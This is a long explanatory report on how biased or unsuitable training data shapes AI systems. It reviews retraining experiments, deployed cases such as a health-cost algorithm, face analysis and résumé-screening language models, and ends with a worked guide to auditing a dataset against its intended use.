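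Association bias remained large even with balanced data throughout. In one test, the researchers had SigLIP, a newer model of this type, choose whether a picture of a man or a picture of a woman better matched a given occupation. For the occupation with the largest gap, the model trained on the original data chose one gender about 69% of the time, and balancing reduced this to 65%. Those figures are for one set of photographs. On two others, the gap between the genders shrank by 12% and 28%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is "impactful but insufficient", and they recommend using balanced data from the start and combining it with corrections during and after training.

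Balancing removed many pictures of people, so the models got better at classifying objects but worse at matching captions to scenes, which often include people. This loss of quality can be avoided, since SigLIP, trained on data filtered for quality, improved slightly at both tasks after balancing.

### Swapping and deleting sentences

Counterfactual augmentation, a common way to balance a text corpus, adds a copy of each relevant sentence with the group changed. For example, it adds "He is a nurse" to a corpus that contains "She is a nurse". A corpus with 90 sentences about female nurses and 10 about male nurses would end up with 100 of each. The method needs no new text from the under-represented group, but it can produce nonsense, such as a sentence about a man giving birth.

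Trhlik and colleagues tested augmentation on BabyLMs, small models trained on about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Words for men made up 2.07% of the corpus and words for women 1.03%. The researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word, which enlarged the corpus by about 59%. To control for the added data, they trained another model on the original corpus plus the same number of randomly duplicated sentences.

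The model trained on swapped sentences was clearly less biased than the original, as measured by the average of its CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. It learned some grammar more slowly but nearly caught up by the end of training. The control model lost about as much performance, but its bias fell only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the swapping rather than the extra text. Repeating the augmented training with four seeds gave similar results.

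The researchers also removed toxic and hateful sentences, which made up 3.39% of the corpus. This lowered bias considerably and performance slightly. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less. When they instead had a much larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting added the larger model's own biases to the corpus.

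A program that randomly changed references to gender and race throughout the corpus gave the best result. It reduced bias more than the gender swaps did and slightly improved performance. Trhlik and colleagues attribute the improved performance to more varied wording and possibly to better word order in poorly written sentences.

### Why recipes and targeted changes give different answers

Yahia and colleagues found that changing the data made little consistent difference to bias, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and Trhlik and colleagues found that it reduced bias. These findings are compatible because the studies changed the data in different ways. Web corpora come from the same societies and mostly contain the same stereotypes, so replacing one with another may barely alter how often a group appears with a trait. Suppose that 90% of the nurses in one corpus are women, and 80% in another.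 In any mixture of the two, between 80% and 90% of the nurses will be women, but adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence brings the share to 50%.

The stereotype score makes the recipes look even more alike because it counts only which wording a model finds likelier, not by how much. A model that learned only these proportions would find "she" likelier than "he" for a nurse whether the data used "she" for 90% or 80% of nurses, so its score on that item would not change. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured the size of the gap, which can show a partial improvement. They also tested the same links between gender and occupation that they had balanced, whereas an overall CrowS-Pairs score combines ten types of bias, most of which a given recipe change was not meant to affect.

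Developers are much more likely to reduce bias if they change the association that matters for the intended use and then measure it than if they choose a "cleaner" corpus and hope that bias falls.

### Whether more data helps

Collecting more data of the same kind can help under-represented groups without reducing stereotypes about them. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times as many as the largest dataset reported before. They also drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. They trained every model on 100 billion examples in total, repeating the smaller datasets many times, so the comparison tests the variety of the data rather than the length of training.

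Going from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard tests, which mostly use Western images, but it did help on tests of cultural diversity. On one such test, where models identify the country in which household objects were photographed, a mid-sized model's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. Languages with little text online also gained more than common ones. Telugu, for example, made up 0.036% of the data, which is about 3.6 million pairs in the smaller dataset and 36 million in the larger one.

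The gender biases did not improve as the dataset grew. At every size, the models chose "male" over "female" for about 85% of randomly selected images, and the links between gender and occupation were just as strong. This is to be expected when the datasets are random samples of a single collection, because a larger sample contains more Telugu captions but the same proportion of male managers.

Wang and colleagues also report that scale narrowed differences in accuracy between groups, but their figures only partly support this. The gap between world regions shrank for all three model sizes, but the gap between rich and poor households shrank slightly for two and grew slightly for the third.

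Changing the mix can help further. The seven rarest languages in the study together made up 0.8% of the data. Raising each to 1% clearly improved results in those languages, with a small loss in the common ones. But a quality filter that kept 5 billion English pairs with high CLIP scores improved results on the Western tests and worsened them on cultural diversity. A developer who used only the standard tests to judge the filter would not notice the damage.

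### Side effects of repairs after training

Retraining is so expensive that many developers try to correct a finished model instead. Chand and colleagues tested four such methods on ten language models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Two find the direction in the model's internal state that separates phrases such as "he is" and "she is", then subtract it. Another edits a small set of the model's parameters. The last adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Each of the 160 experiments targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four kinds.

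The main measure multiplies two StereoSet results:

combined score = language score × min(S, 100 − S)/50

The combined score is calculated from the language score, which is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an unrelated one, and the stereotype score, S. Only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved the combined score for the bias they targeted. The combined score got significantly worse in 31.5% of the checks on the other three biases. Experiments that targeted bias about professions lowered the combined score for professions by 3.16 points on average.

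The combined score can fall even when bias decreases, because it also depends on language ability. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 72. If a repair reduces these to 75 and 55, the model prefers the stereotype less often, but its combined score drops to 67.5. Some of the drops in the study were of this kind, and smaller models generally lost more of their language ability. The religion results are uncertain because they come from only 78 items.

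Over two-thirds of Chand and colleagues' checks on other biases found no significant harm, and some repairs reduced both the targeted bias and another one. They had expected side effects to be inevitable, because a model learns ideas such as religion and ethnicity from the same sentences and may store them together. The parameter-editing method lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of its experiments, though its effects varied greatly between models. The results also show that a developer who tests only the bias being corrected can easily miss new harm. The same is true of changes to the training data, as the recipe without FLAN showed.

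### Training on machine-written text

The web now contains a lot of text written by language models, and some of it ends up in new training datasets. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested the effect of training a model on its own output. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then ran five rounds in which the model generated new biographies and was trained on them.

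To measure bias, the researchers asked the model to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician, for a human-written biography. They compared how often it chose correctly for men and women in the same profession, then combined the differences into one gap, where zero would mean equal accuracy. They also had the model generate biographies in two ways. It either continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography, so that roughly half of the text was its own, or wrote a whole biography after seeing three examples. The general knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would give about 25%.

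| Round | Gap (continued biographies) | Knowledge score | Gap (whole biographies) | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

With continued biographies, the gender gap grew by almost half over five rounds. The changes mostly exaggerated existing patterns, so the model increasingly recognised female nurses better than male ones and male professors better than female ones. With whole biographies, the gap rose for two rounds and then fell almost to its starting level. By then the model was doing no better than guessing on the knowledge test, so the smaller gap is not much of a success.

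Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. Round 1 supports this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score barely moved. Their other evidence is weaker. With continued biographies, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. But they measured it on each round's own training text, and machine-written text is often easier to predict. The bias measures also give conflicting results. On SoFA, another benchmark of gender stereotypes, bias doubled over the same five rounds, while the CrowS-Pairs score for gender ended slightly lower than it began.

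The experiment is a severe test because the model learned only from its latest output. The researchers cite other work in which keeping enough human text in the mix prevented or slowed the general decline. When they restarted from the original model in each round, so that errors could not build up in its parameters, the gap still widened but less steadily. Artificial text can also reduce bias, as the swapped sentences in the BabyLM corpus did. The swaps changed the proportions on purpose, while a model writing freely tends to repeat or exaggerate those it has learned.

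### How the model's design contributes

*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues that data is only part of the cause of bias. A model's design can add to the harm, and changing the design may be less work than collecting comprehensive data. *Bias in the Machine* summarises Hooker's case against relying on data alone. To correct a dataset, a developer must know in advance which sensitive characteristics will matter and label them completely and reliably, which is rarely possible. Even then, a model may pick up the same information from other features.

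Hooker's examples of design choices include the length of training and the use of differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can influence a model. Both can change accuracy for under-represented groups. When each record has little influence, the model still learns patterns that appear in many records but may not learn one that appears in only a few dozen.

The retraining experiments support parts of this argument. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that association bias grew when models trained for longer on the same unbalanced data. Pythia models trained on identical data with different seeds had very different scores for some types of bias. The cockpit example also illustrates the point about other features. But swapping or balancing the data reduced bias without any change to the design, so design is an additional cause, and the data still needs to be examined.

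### What is unknown about the largest models

None of these studies retrained a language model with more than about 1 billion parameters on changed data. The largest model Yahia and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters, but they followed it through training without changing its data. The image-text models were also small, and those in the 100-billion-pair study had at most about 600 million parameters. The leading chatbots are far larger and have more extensive post-training.

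Trhlik and colleagues offer some evidence that small models can stand in for bigger ones. When they applied several repair methods to finished models, a BabyLM's bias and performance shifted in almost the same way as BERT's, with a correlation of 0.98. But the calculation rests on only a few methods and uses the combination of measures that matches best, which inflates the figure. It also doesn't directly test retraining, since they never retrained BERT. And BERT is very small, and it fills in missing words instead of writing replies.

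Bias could become harder or easier to correct as models grow. Trhlik and colleagues found that better-performing models tended to be more biased, with correlations of 0.83 among 9 BabyLMs and 0.75 among 16 standard models. Larger models might therefore learn stereotypes more thoroughly. But Chand and colleagues found that larger models kept more of their language ability when their bias was corrected, so developers may be able to apply stronger corrections to them.

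The benchmarks are also narrow, which adds to the uncertainty. The language tests are in English, and several experiments cover only gender and occupation. A chatbot could score 50 on every stereotype test and still give worse medical advice to people who write in African American Language. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising changes to the data, then checking those changes on larger models before relying on them.

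## What deployed systems show about unsuitable data and its repair

Retraining experiments isolate the effect of the data, but mostly on small models and artificial tests. Deployed systems show what unsuitable data does to patients, travellers and job applicants. This evidence is harder to interpret, because a company that repairs a product may change the data, the model and the settings at once, and rarely tells outsiders which of these it changed.

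### A health programme that predicted cost instead of need

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps to choose the patients. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million Americans a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. They had its scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital.

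The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147, compared with $4,995 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

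The fault was label bias. The programme was meant for people who needed care, but the label recorded how much insurers had spent on each patient. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other obstacles to care, such as transport, childcare, discrimination by doctors and low trust in them. A perfect prediction of cost would have reproduced this difference, so more claims data of the same kind could not have removed the bias. The manufacturer confirmed this when it repeated the analysis on its own 3.7 million patients, about 75 times as many as the hospital's, and found the same problem.

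To test other labels, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, again without race. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%:

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
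| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. Compared with the cost model, the new model selected patients who had about 40% more chronic conditions but about a quarter less spending. Which label is better depends on the intended use, and the cost label suits an insurer that only wants to forecast its bills.

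The study's best-known result is larger, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at that threshold were equally healthy. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which a working model would have to predict. The rise shows how far the original selection was from one based on need, and no retrained model achieved it.

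The manufacturer also tried a repair, replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health while keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. Before the change, Black patients in its national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Afterwards the excess was 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Because only the label changed, this is unusually clear evidence about the effect of the data. However, the test used stored records, and the study did not follow patients under a system with a better label. In 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer were still hoping to put one into a future version.

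The new label, a count of chronic conditions, also has weaknesses. It gives mild and severe conditions the same weight, and it omits undiagnosed illnesses, which patients who rarely see a doctor may have. If poor access to care leaves illnesses undiagnosed as well as lowering spending, the count will still understate some patients' needs.

Review by doctors barely raised the share of Black patients in the programme. They made up 19.2% of those who joined. If the hospital had randomly picked as many people from each band of risk scores as joined from it, the share would have been 18.3%. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Doctors' decisions also depended on administrative rules, so the comparison does not test their judgment alone, but a hospital could not have relied on doctors to correct the scores.

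### Commercial face analysis

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, all sold software that labelled faces as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) suspected that ordinary tests missed errors, because the test images mostly showed light-skinned people. In IJB-A, a US government collection designed to be geographically diverse, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

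They built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product got wrong:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
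| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The mix of people in a test set can hide a gap like this. If the error rate for each group were unchanged, Microsoft's product would have had an overall error of about 2.2% instead of 6.3% on a test set with IJB-A's mix of people. Neither skin type nor sex alone explains the pattern, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

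The African portraits tended to be of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore separately analyzed the 437 portraits from South Africa, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker skin. All three products again did worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's misclassified 23.8% of them and no one from the other groups.

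Unrepresentative training data is a likely cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm this because none of the companies' documentation mentioned what data they had trained on. They also note that skin colour may not be the whole problem. The training data may have lacked certain face shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman, that were more common among the darker-skinned women in the test.

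All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's error rate for this group must have dropped to about 3% or less, and that of one of the other two companies to about 4%. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies improved the products for this group without making them worse for other people.

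Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%. These error rates suggest that publicity, rather than industry-wide improvement, drove the repairs, although nobody had measured the two companies' products a year earlier. The repairs may also have achieved less than the audit measured, because Buolamwini and Gebru had made their portraits available for download and a company could have tuned its product to those faces or similar ones. High accuracy on posed official portraits may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

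### Face recognition in government tests

Labelling a face as male or female is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The US standards institute NIST, which tests recognition software from companies around the world, published its first large study of demographic differences in 2019 and found them in most of the algorithms it tested.

Face recognition software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. It can miss a true match (a false negative) or match two different people (a false positive). False negatives often come from poor photographs, for instance when a camera underexposes dark skin. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics* says one possible cause is a group's under-representation in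 the training images.

Face recognition has become much more accurate. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by the scientist who presents NIST's results, describes searching for a 2004 portrait of himself among those of 12 million other people. Around 2023, leading algorithms could find it from a photograph of him turned 60 degrees from the camera. By 2026, they could find it from a full profile.

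The gaps between groups have not closed. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) reports how often one algorithm, at a single threshold, wrongly matched two different people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. The rate was about 1 in 16,000 pairs for Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest. NIST says leading algorithms generally still produce more false positives for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and the very young.

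Small error rates matter more when software searches a large database, because each search makes many comparisons. As an approximation:

chance of a false match in a search ≈ number of similar people in the database × false match rate for one pair

In a simplified example from NIST, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software never confuses a woman with a man. Its false match rate is 1 in 100,000 for two women and 1 in 10 million for two men. A woman who is not in the database has about a 20,000/100,000, or 20%, chance of a false match. (The exact figure is 18%, because one search can produce several false matches.) For a man, the chance is 0.8%. If the operator searches for 1,000 such women and 1,000 such men, about 200 women and 8 men will be falsely matched, even though women are a minority in the database.

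The makeup of the database can widen or narrow a gap that comes from the algorithm. In a search test that Grother presented in June 2026, with the threshold set for a false match in 1 search in 500, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women returned the wrong person. East Asian women are also the largest group in the database that NIST describes for such tests, about 94,000 of 350,000 people, so the software has more chances to confuse one with another.

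Algorithms differ greatly on the same test, so large gaps are not inevitable. After adjusting for the size of each group in the database, NIST estimated that the false match rate was about 60 times as high for West African women as for East European women with one algorithm, and about 4 times as high with another. NIST also reports that some developers have addressed the differences since 2019. For the related task of estimating age from a photograph, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and demographic gaps are falling among the newest algorithms.

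NIST attributes the unequal false positive rates to developers not training the algorithms on diverse data and not training them to equalise those rates. Collecting more varied faces would not change the training goal, so it might not close the gap. The organisation using the software can also reduce false positives without retraining by setting one threshold for everyone, based on the group with the highest rate, but the software will then miss more true matches in every group.

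The harm from a face recognition error depends on how the system is used. At an aircraft gate, almost everyone is in the database, and a false negative usually means the passenger has to show a boarding pass. A shop or stadium that looks for a short list of suspects mostly scans innocent people, so they are the ones harmed by false positives. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used such a system, which produced thousands of false matches. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using facial surveillance for five years.

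Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that a more accurate model for predictive policing would still raise many of the same ethical concerns. They think the underlying system needs to change when ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of information available to a model. In such cases, it may be more sensible not to deploy the model than to collect more data for it.

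### Chest scans and the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020, researchers published hundreds of models meant to diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans or to predict how ill a patient would become. Michael Roberts and colleagues reviewed them in 2021, in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans*. They found 2,212 studies, of which 62 passed screening for quality and documentation. They judged none of the models in those 62 studies fit for clinical use, because of flaws in the methods, biases in the data, or both.

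Part of the trouble was that researchers had assembled datasets in a hurry. Many took images of COVID-19 patients from one source and images of other patients from another. One popular source of comparison images was a collection of X-rays from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were mostly adults. A model could score well on such data by learning to tell children from adults, which would not help a hospital diagnose COVID-19.

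Suppose a dataset has 1,000 X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and 1,000 of children without it. A model that recognises only adult ribs will be right every time, including on test images held back from the same dataset. If a hospital uses the model on 1,000 adults, of whom 100 have COVID-19, the model will flag all 1,000, and 90% of its warnings will be false. Adding a few hundred X-rays of adults without the disease, taken on the same machines used for the COVID-19 patients, would help more than adding thousands from the same two sources.

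Roberts and colleagues also warned about "Frankenstein" datasets, assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. A researcher who trained a model on one dataset and tested it on another could unknowingly use some of the same images for both, which would make the model look better than it is.

The researchers could have avoided much of this by collecting both kinds of image from the same hospitals and age groups and testing the models on patients from elsewhere. This would have been slow and difficult in the first months of a pandemic, but without it, no hospital could safely use the models. The reasonable response was to keep them out of clinics until better data existed, because disclosing their flaws would not have made them useful for diagnosis.

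### Language models that screen job applicants

A language model that screens job applicants is usually trained on a general corpus, not on data made for screening. The employer then supplies the job description and instructions. Any unfairness could come from the pretraining text, the post-training, or the wording of the employer's prompt.

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used another language model to write résumés for 14 jobs in India, then added or removed qualifications to make 210 versions. Fifteen experts from the relevant fields checked whether the versions meant to be stronger were.

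To test for bias, the researchers attached different names to otherwise identical résumés. Some surnames were common among the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects because of past discrimination, and others were not. They found no statistically significant link between the type of surname and an applicant's score or chance of making the shortlist. They ran a parallel test with American surnames and reported little or no bias in any of the four models.

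Individual scores could still differ widely. For one weakened IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave two otherwise identical surgeon résumés 30 and 70. The researchers picked these pairs from thousands of scores after seeing the results, and the differences went in both directions, so the pairs are weak evidence of bias against any group. But they show that an applicant's score can depend on something irrelevant, which is unfair to that applicant even if the errors average out.

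The order of the résumés had a much clearer effect. When Roy and colleagues showed the four models two résumés and asked which applicant was stronger, all four chose correctly more often if the stronger applicant's résumé came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose correctly less than half the time. An employer can reduce this problem without new training data, for instance by asking about each pair in both orders.

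When the researchers removed three required skills from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score for it fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time. An audit that recorded only yes-or-no decisions would have missed the drop, and it could miss a difference between groups in the same way.

The earlier audits that Roy and colleagues review often did find bias. Several from 2024 reported racial and gender disparities when GPT models or text-matching systems ranked résumés. A large experiment in 2025 found that language models scored candidates with women's names higher, and candidates with Black men's names lower, when qualifications were comparable. Results for caste are mixed. One study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another found that names in interview transcripts had no significant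 effect.

It is too early to conclude that newer models have solved the problem. The audits used different models, names, jobs and countries, so their results may differ for reasons other than improvements in the models. Roy and colleagues also tested a screening system of their own design with artificial résumés, and a commercial product may behave differently if it adds filters or instructions. An employer still needs to test its own system on the jobs it is filling. It also cannot count on recruiters to catch the errors, since Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations from a language model changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

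### Separating the data from other changes

Suppose a company adds more varied faces to its training data, switches to a larger model and raises the matching threshold, all in one release, and the product's error rate for one group falls from 30% to 5%. Including or omitting each change gives eight possible versions of the product, but outside auditors can test only the version with none of the changes and the version with all three. They can't tell from those two whether the new faces account for nearly all of the improvement or almost none of it, or whether two of the changes work only in combination.

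Many repairs to deployed systems may not involve the training data. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that a company must often correct a deployed model too quickly to retrain it from scratch. They add that a system's users and uses can change after release. A product's error rate can therefore rise or fall even if the company doesn't change the product.

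The health programme is the exception among these cases because the manufacturer changed only the label. The face-analysis companies could have produced similar evidence by retraining their old models on their new data, as researchers do in controlled experiments, and publishing the results for each group.

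## How to audit a dataset against an intended use

A dataset audit checks a dataset's origin, content, labels and gaps against a stated purpose. There is no agreed procedure. *State of abdominal CT datasets*, a review of public scan collections, found no established quality checklist for such data, so it adapted three sets of guidelines written for related purposes. The eight steps here start with the cheap checks, because finding a serious fault early can save a developer the cost of training a model.

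All of them use the same invented example. A city office gets 500 messages a week in three languages, A, B and C. Clerks read each message and send it to one of 20 desks, such as housing or school enrolment. The office wants software to do the sorting and has 10,000 old messages to train it on.

### Write down the use and the tolerable errors

"Good data" is too vague a claim to audit. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* that an audit needs a specific claim that names the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the acceptance criterion. They write about whether a system keeps working when conditions change, but a dataset audit needs the same elements. The office claims that a tool trained on its old messages will send no more than 10% of messages in each language to the wrong desk when people type them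 into the city's web form. It chose 10% because clerks who can read the language make mistakes at about that rate.

The office also writes down who is affected and how an error harms them. The answer to a misdirected message usually arrives three days late, which is tolerable for someone seeking a parking permit but not for a family facing eviction that week. The office therefore excludes emergencies from the intended use and provides a telephone line for them.

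The statement is precise enough if two people applying it to the same test results would reach the same verdict. It should also specify what happens if the system fails. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of monitoring methods for chest X-ray models, set a minimum AUC of 0.75 in advance for its two models. (AUC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.) The models scored 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol didn't specify what to do if both models failed, so the researchers kept both and disclosed the change. That was honest, and harmless in a study of monitoring, but a company with a product to release could use the same gap to excuse a failure.

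Owotogbe and colleagues drew their requirements from 74 papers and then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. Nobody has yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits, so they are a reasonable list of what to cover, but following them doesn't guarantee that an audit will catch a fault.

### Trace where the data came from

For each part of the dataset, the auditor notes who produced it, when and through which channel, and how many records each later stage removed. The best evidence is a count of records by group at every stage, from the original source to the final dataset. These counts show where a group's records were lost, and the auditor can sometimes recover them.

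In the example, the web form had no version in C until last year. Speakers of C mostly went to the counter, where nobody kept a written record. The few C messages on file therefore all come from one year and from people who were quick to try a new form. These messages may differ from what other speakers of C would write.

The CT review rated each dataset's risk of bias as low, moderate or high in seven categories, and entered "not available" where the documentation was too thin to judge. Auditors often treat missing documentation as a sign that nothing is wrong, and the "not available" entry avoided that mistake.

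Duplicates are another common problem, as the "Frankenstein" COVID-19 datasets showed. *From benchmark to user*, an audit of a prototype that screens photographs for oral disease, recommends searching every part of the data with a method that recognises mirrored and rotated copies, checking that copies have the same label, and treating the number found as a lower bound. The last precaution is warranted because one of the audit's own searches skipped the check for mirrored images due to a programming error.

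### Compare coverage with the target population

The coverage ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the target population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Language | Share of users | Training messages | Share of messages | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 8,500 | 85% | 1.42 |
| B | 30% | 1,400 | 14% | 0.47 |
| C | 10% | 100 | 1% | 0.10 |

The user shares come from a count of visitors, callers and writers, because the message file contains nothing about people who never used the form.

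The number of records matters as well as the ratios. The 100 messages in C average five per desk, and some desks will have none. A file of 1,000 messages with perfect ratios would still contain only 100 in C. To judge whether 100 is enough, the office can train the tool on 25, 50 and then all 100, and compare its errors on other messages in C. If the errors are still falling steeply at 100, more messages would help. Reweighting would correct the ratios, but the tool would still learn C from the same 100 messages.

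An automatic quality score can miss a gap like this. ETSI's *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines 18 metrics with formulas. ETSI is a European standards organisation, and the partners who tested the metrics also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset on all 18. In its announcement, ETSI sorts them into four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
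|---|---|
| Basic quality | Completeness, accuracy, reliability, consistency, precision, integrity, redundancy, uniqueness |
| Usability | Availability, coverage, lineage, traceability, timeliness |
| Fairness | Label quality, measurement bias, representation bias |
| Privacy | Anonymity, confidentiality |

Most of the metrics are simple ratios. Completeness, for instance, is the number of filled cells divided by the number of required cells. ETSI tried ten of the metrics on simulated jet-engine readings and eight on the 32,561 training records of Adult, the 1994 census data:

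| Metric | Result for Adult | What ETSI checked |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Missing values in 14 columns |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% | 24 pairs of identical records |
| Consistency | 100% | Two rules, such as no "never-married" husbands or wives |
| Coverage | 100% | Whether all five racial categories appear |
| Label quality | 100% | Income labels of 153 people |
| Representation bias | 0.36 | Women's rate of high income divided by men's |
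| Anonymity | 100% risk | Whether age, race, sex and country can single out one person |
| Confidentiality | 0% | Whether sensitive fields are masked or encrypted |

The perfect coverage score means only that each racial category appears at least once. By the same formula, the office's file would score three languages out of three, even with only one message in C. ETSI's written definition of coverage mentions underrepresented groups, but the formula doesn't include the number of records in each group.

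ETSI also uses "representation bias" for a ratio of outcomes, which is closer to association bias. In the Adult data, 10.9% of women and 30.6% of men have high incomes, a ratio of about 0.36. ETSI treats any ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of bias, but this one may partly reflect actual earnings in 1994. The metric does not measure women's share of the records, which is only 33% although women are about half of all adults.

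The metrics are useful for finding blank cells, duplicates and people a stranger could identify. ETSI concludes that assessing data quality is not a mechanical process, and that many of the metrics need information from outside the dataset. To check whether the right people are in the data, an auditor still has to compare each group's share with an outside count.

### Check what the labels measure

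The office's file records which desk a clerk first sent each message to, but the tool should predict which desk can answer it. Many clerks could not read C and sent messages written in it to general enquiries. A tool trained on these labels would learn to send them there too.

To find such errors, people who know the subject relabel a sample without seeing the old labels, and the auditor compares the old and new labels for each group. Two clerks who read C check all 100 messages in C and find that 36 went to the wrong desk. Those errors are 0.36% of the whole file. A random check of 200 labels would include about two messages in C and would probably miss the pattern, so the auditor has to sample each group separately.

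The evidence is sufficient if the old and new labels rarely differ in any group and the relabellers mostly agree with each other. If the two clerks disagreed on a fifth of the messages, the office would first have to decide what each desk does.

A label can also be recorded correctly and still measure the wrong thing, as the health programme's cost label did. The usual accuracy scores cannot reveal this because, as Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) point out in *The Gold in Bias*, they assume the labels reliably represent the truth. For the same reason, a tool that copied the clerks' mistakes would score well on a test set that contained them.

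A perfect score on a label check can prove little, as ETSI's check of the Adult data shows. ETSI selected the people with capital gains above $50,000 and confirmed that all 153 were labeled as having a total income above $50,000. The check covered only 0.5% of the records, and ETSI chose them by a rule that made wrong labels unlikely.

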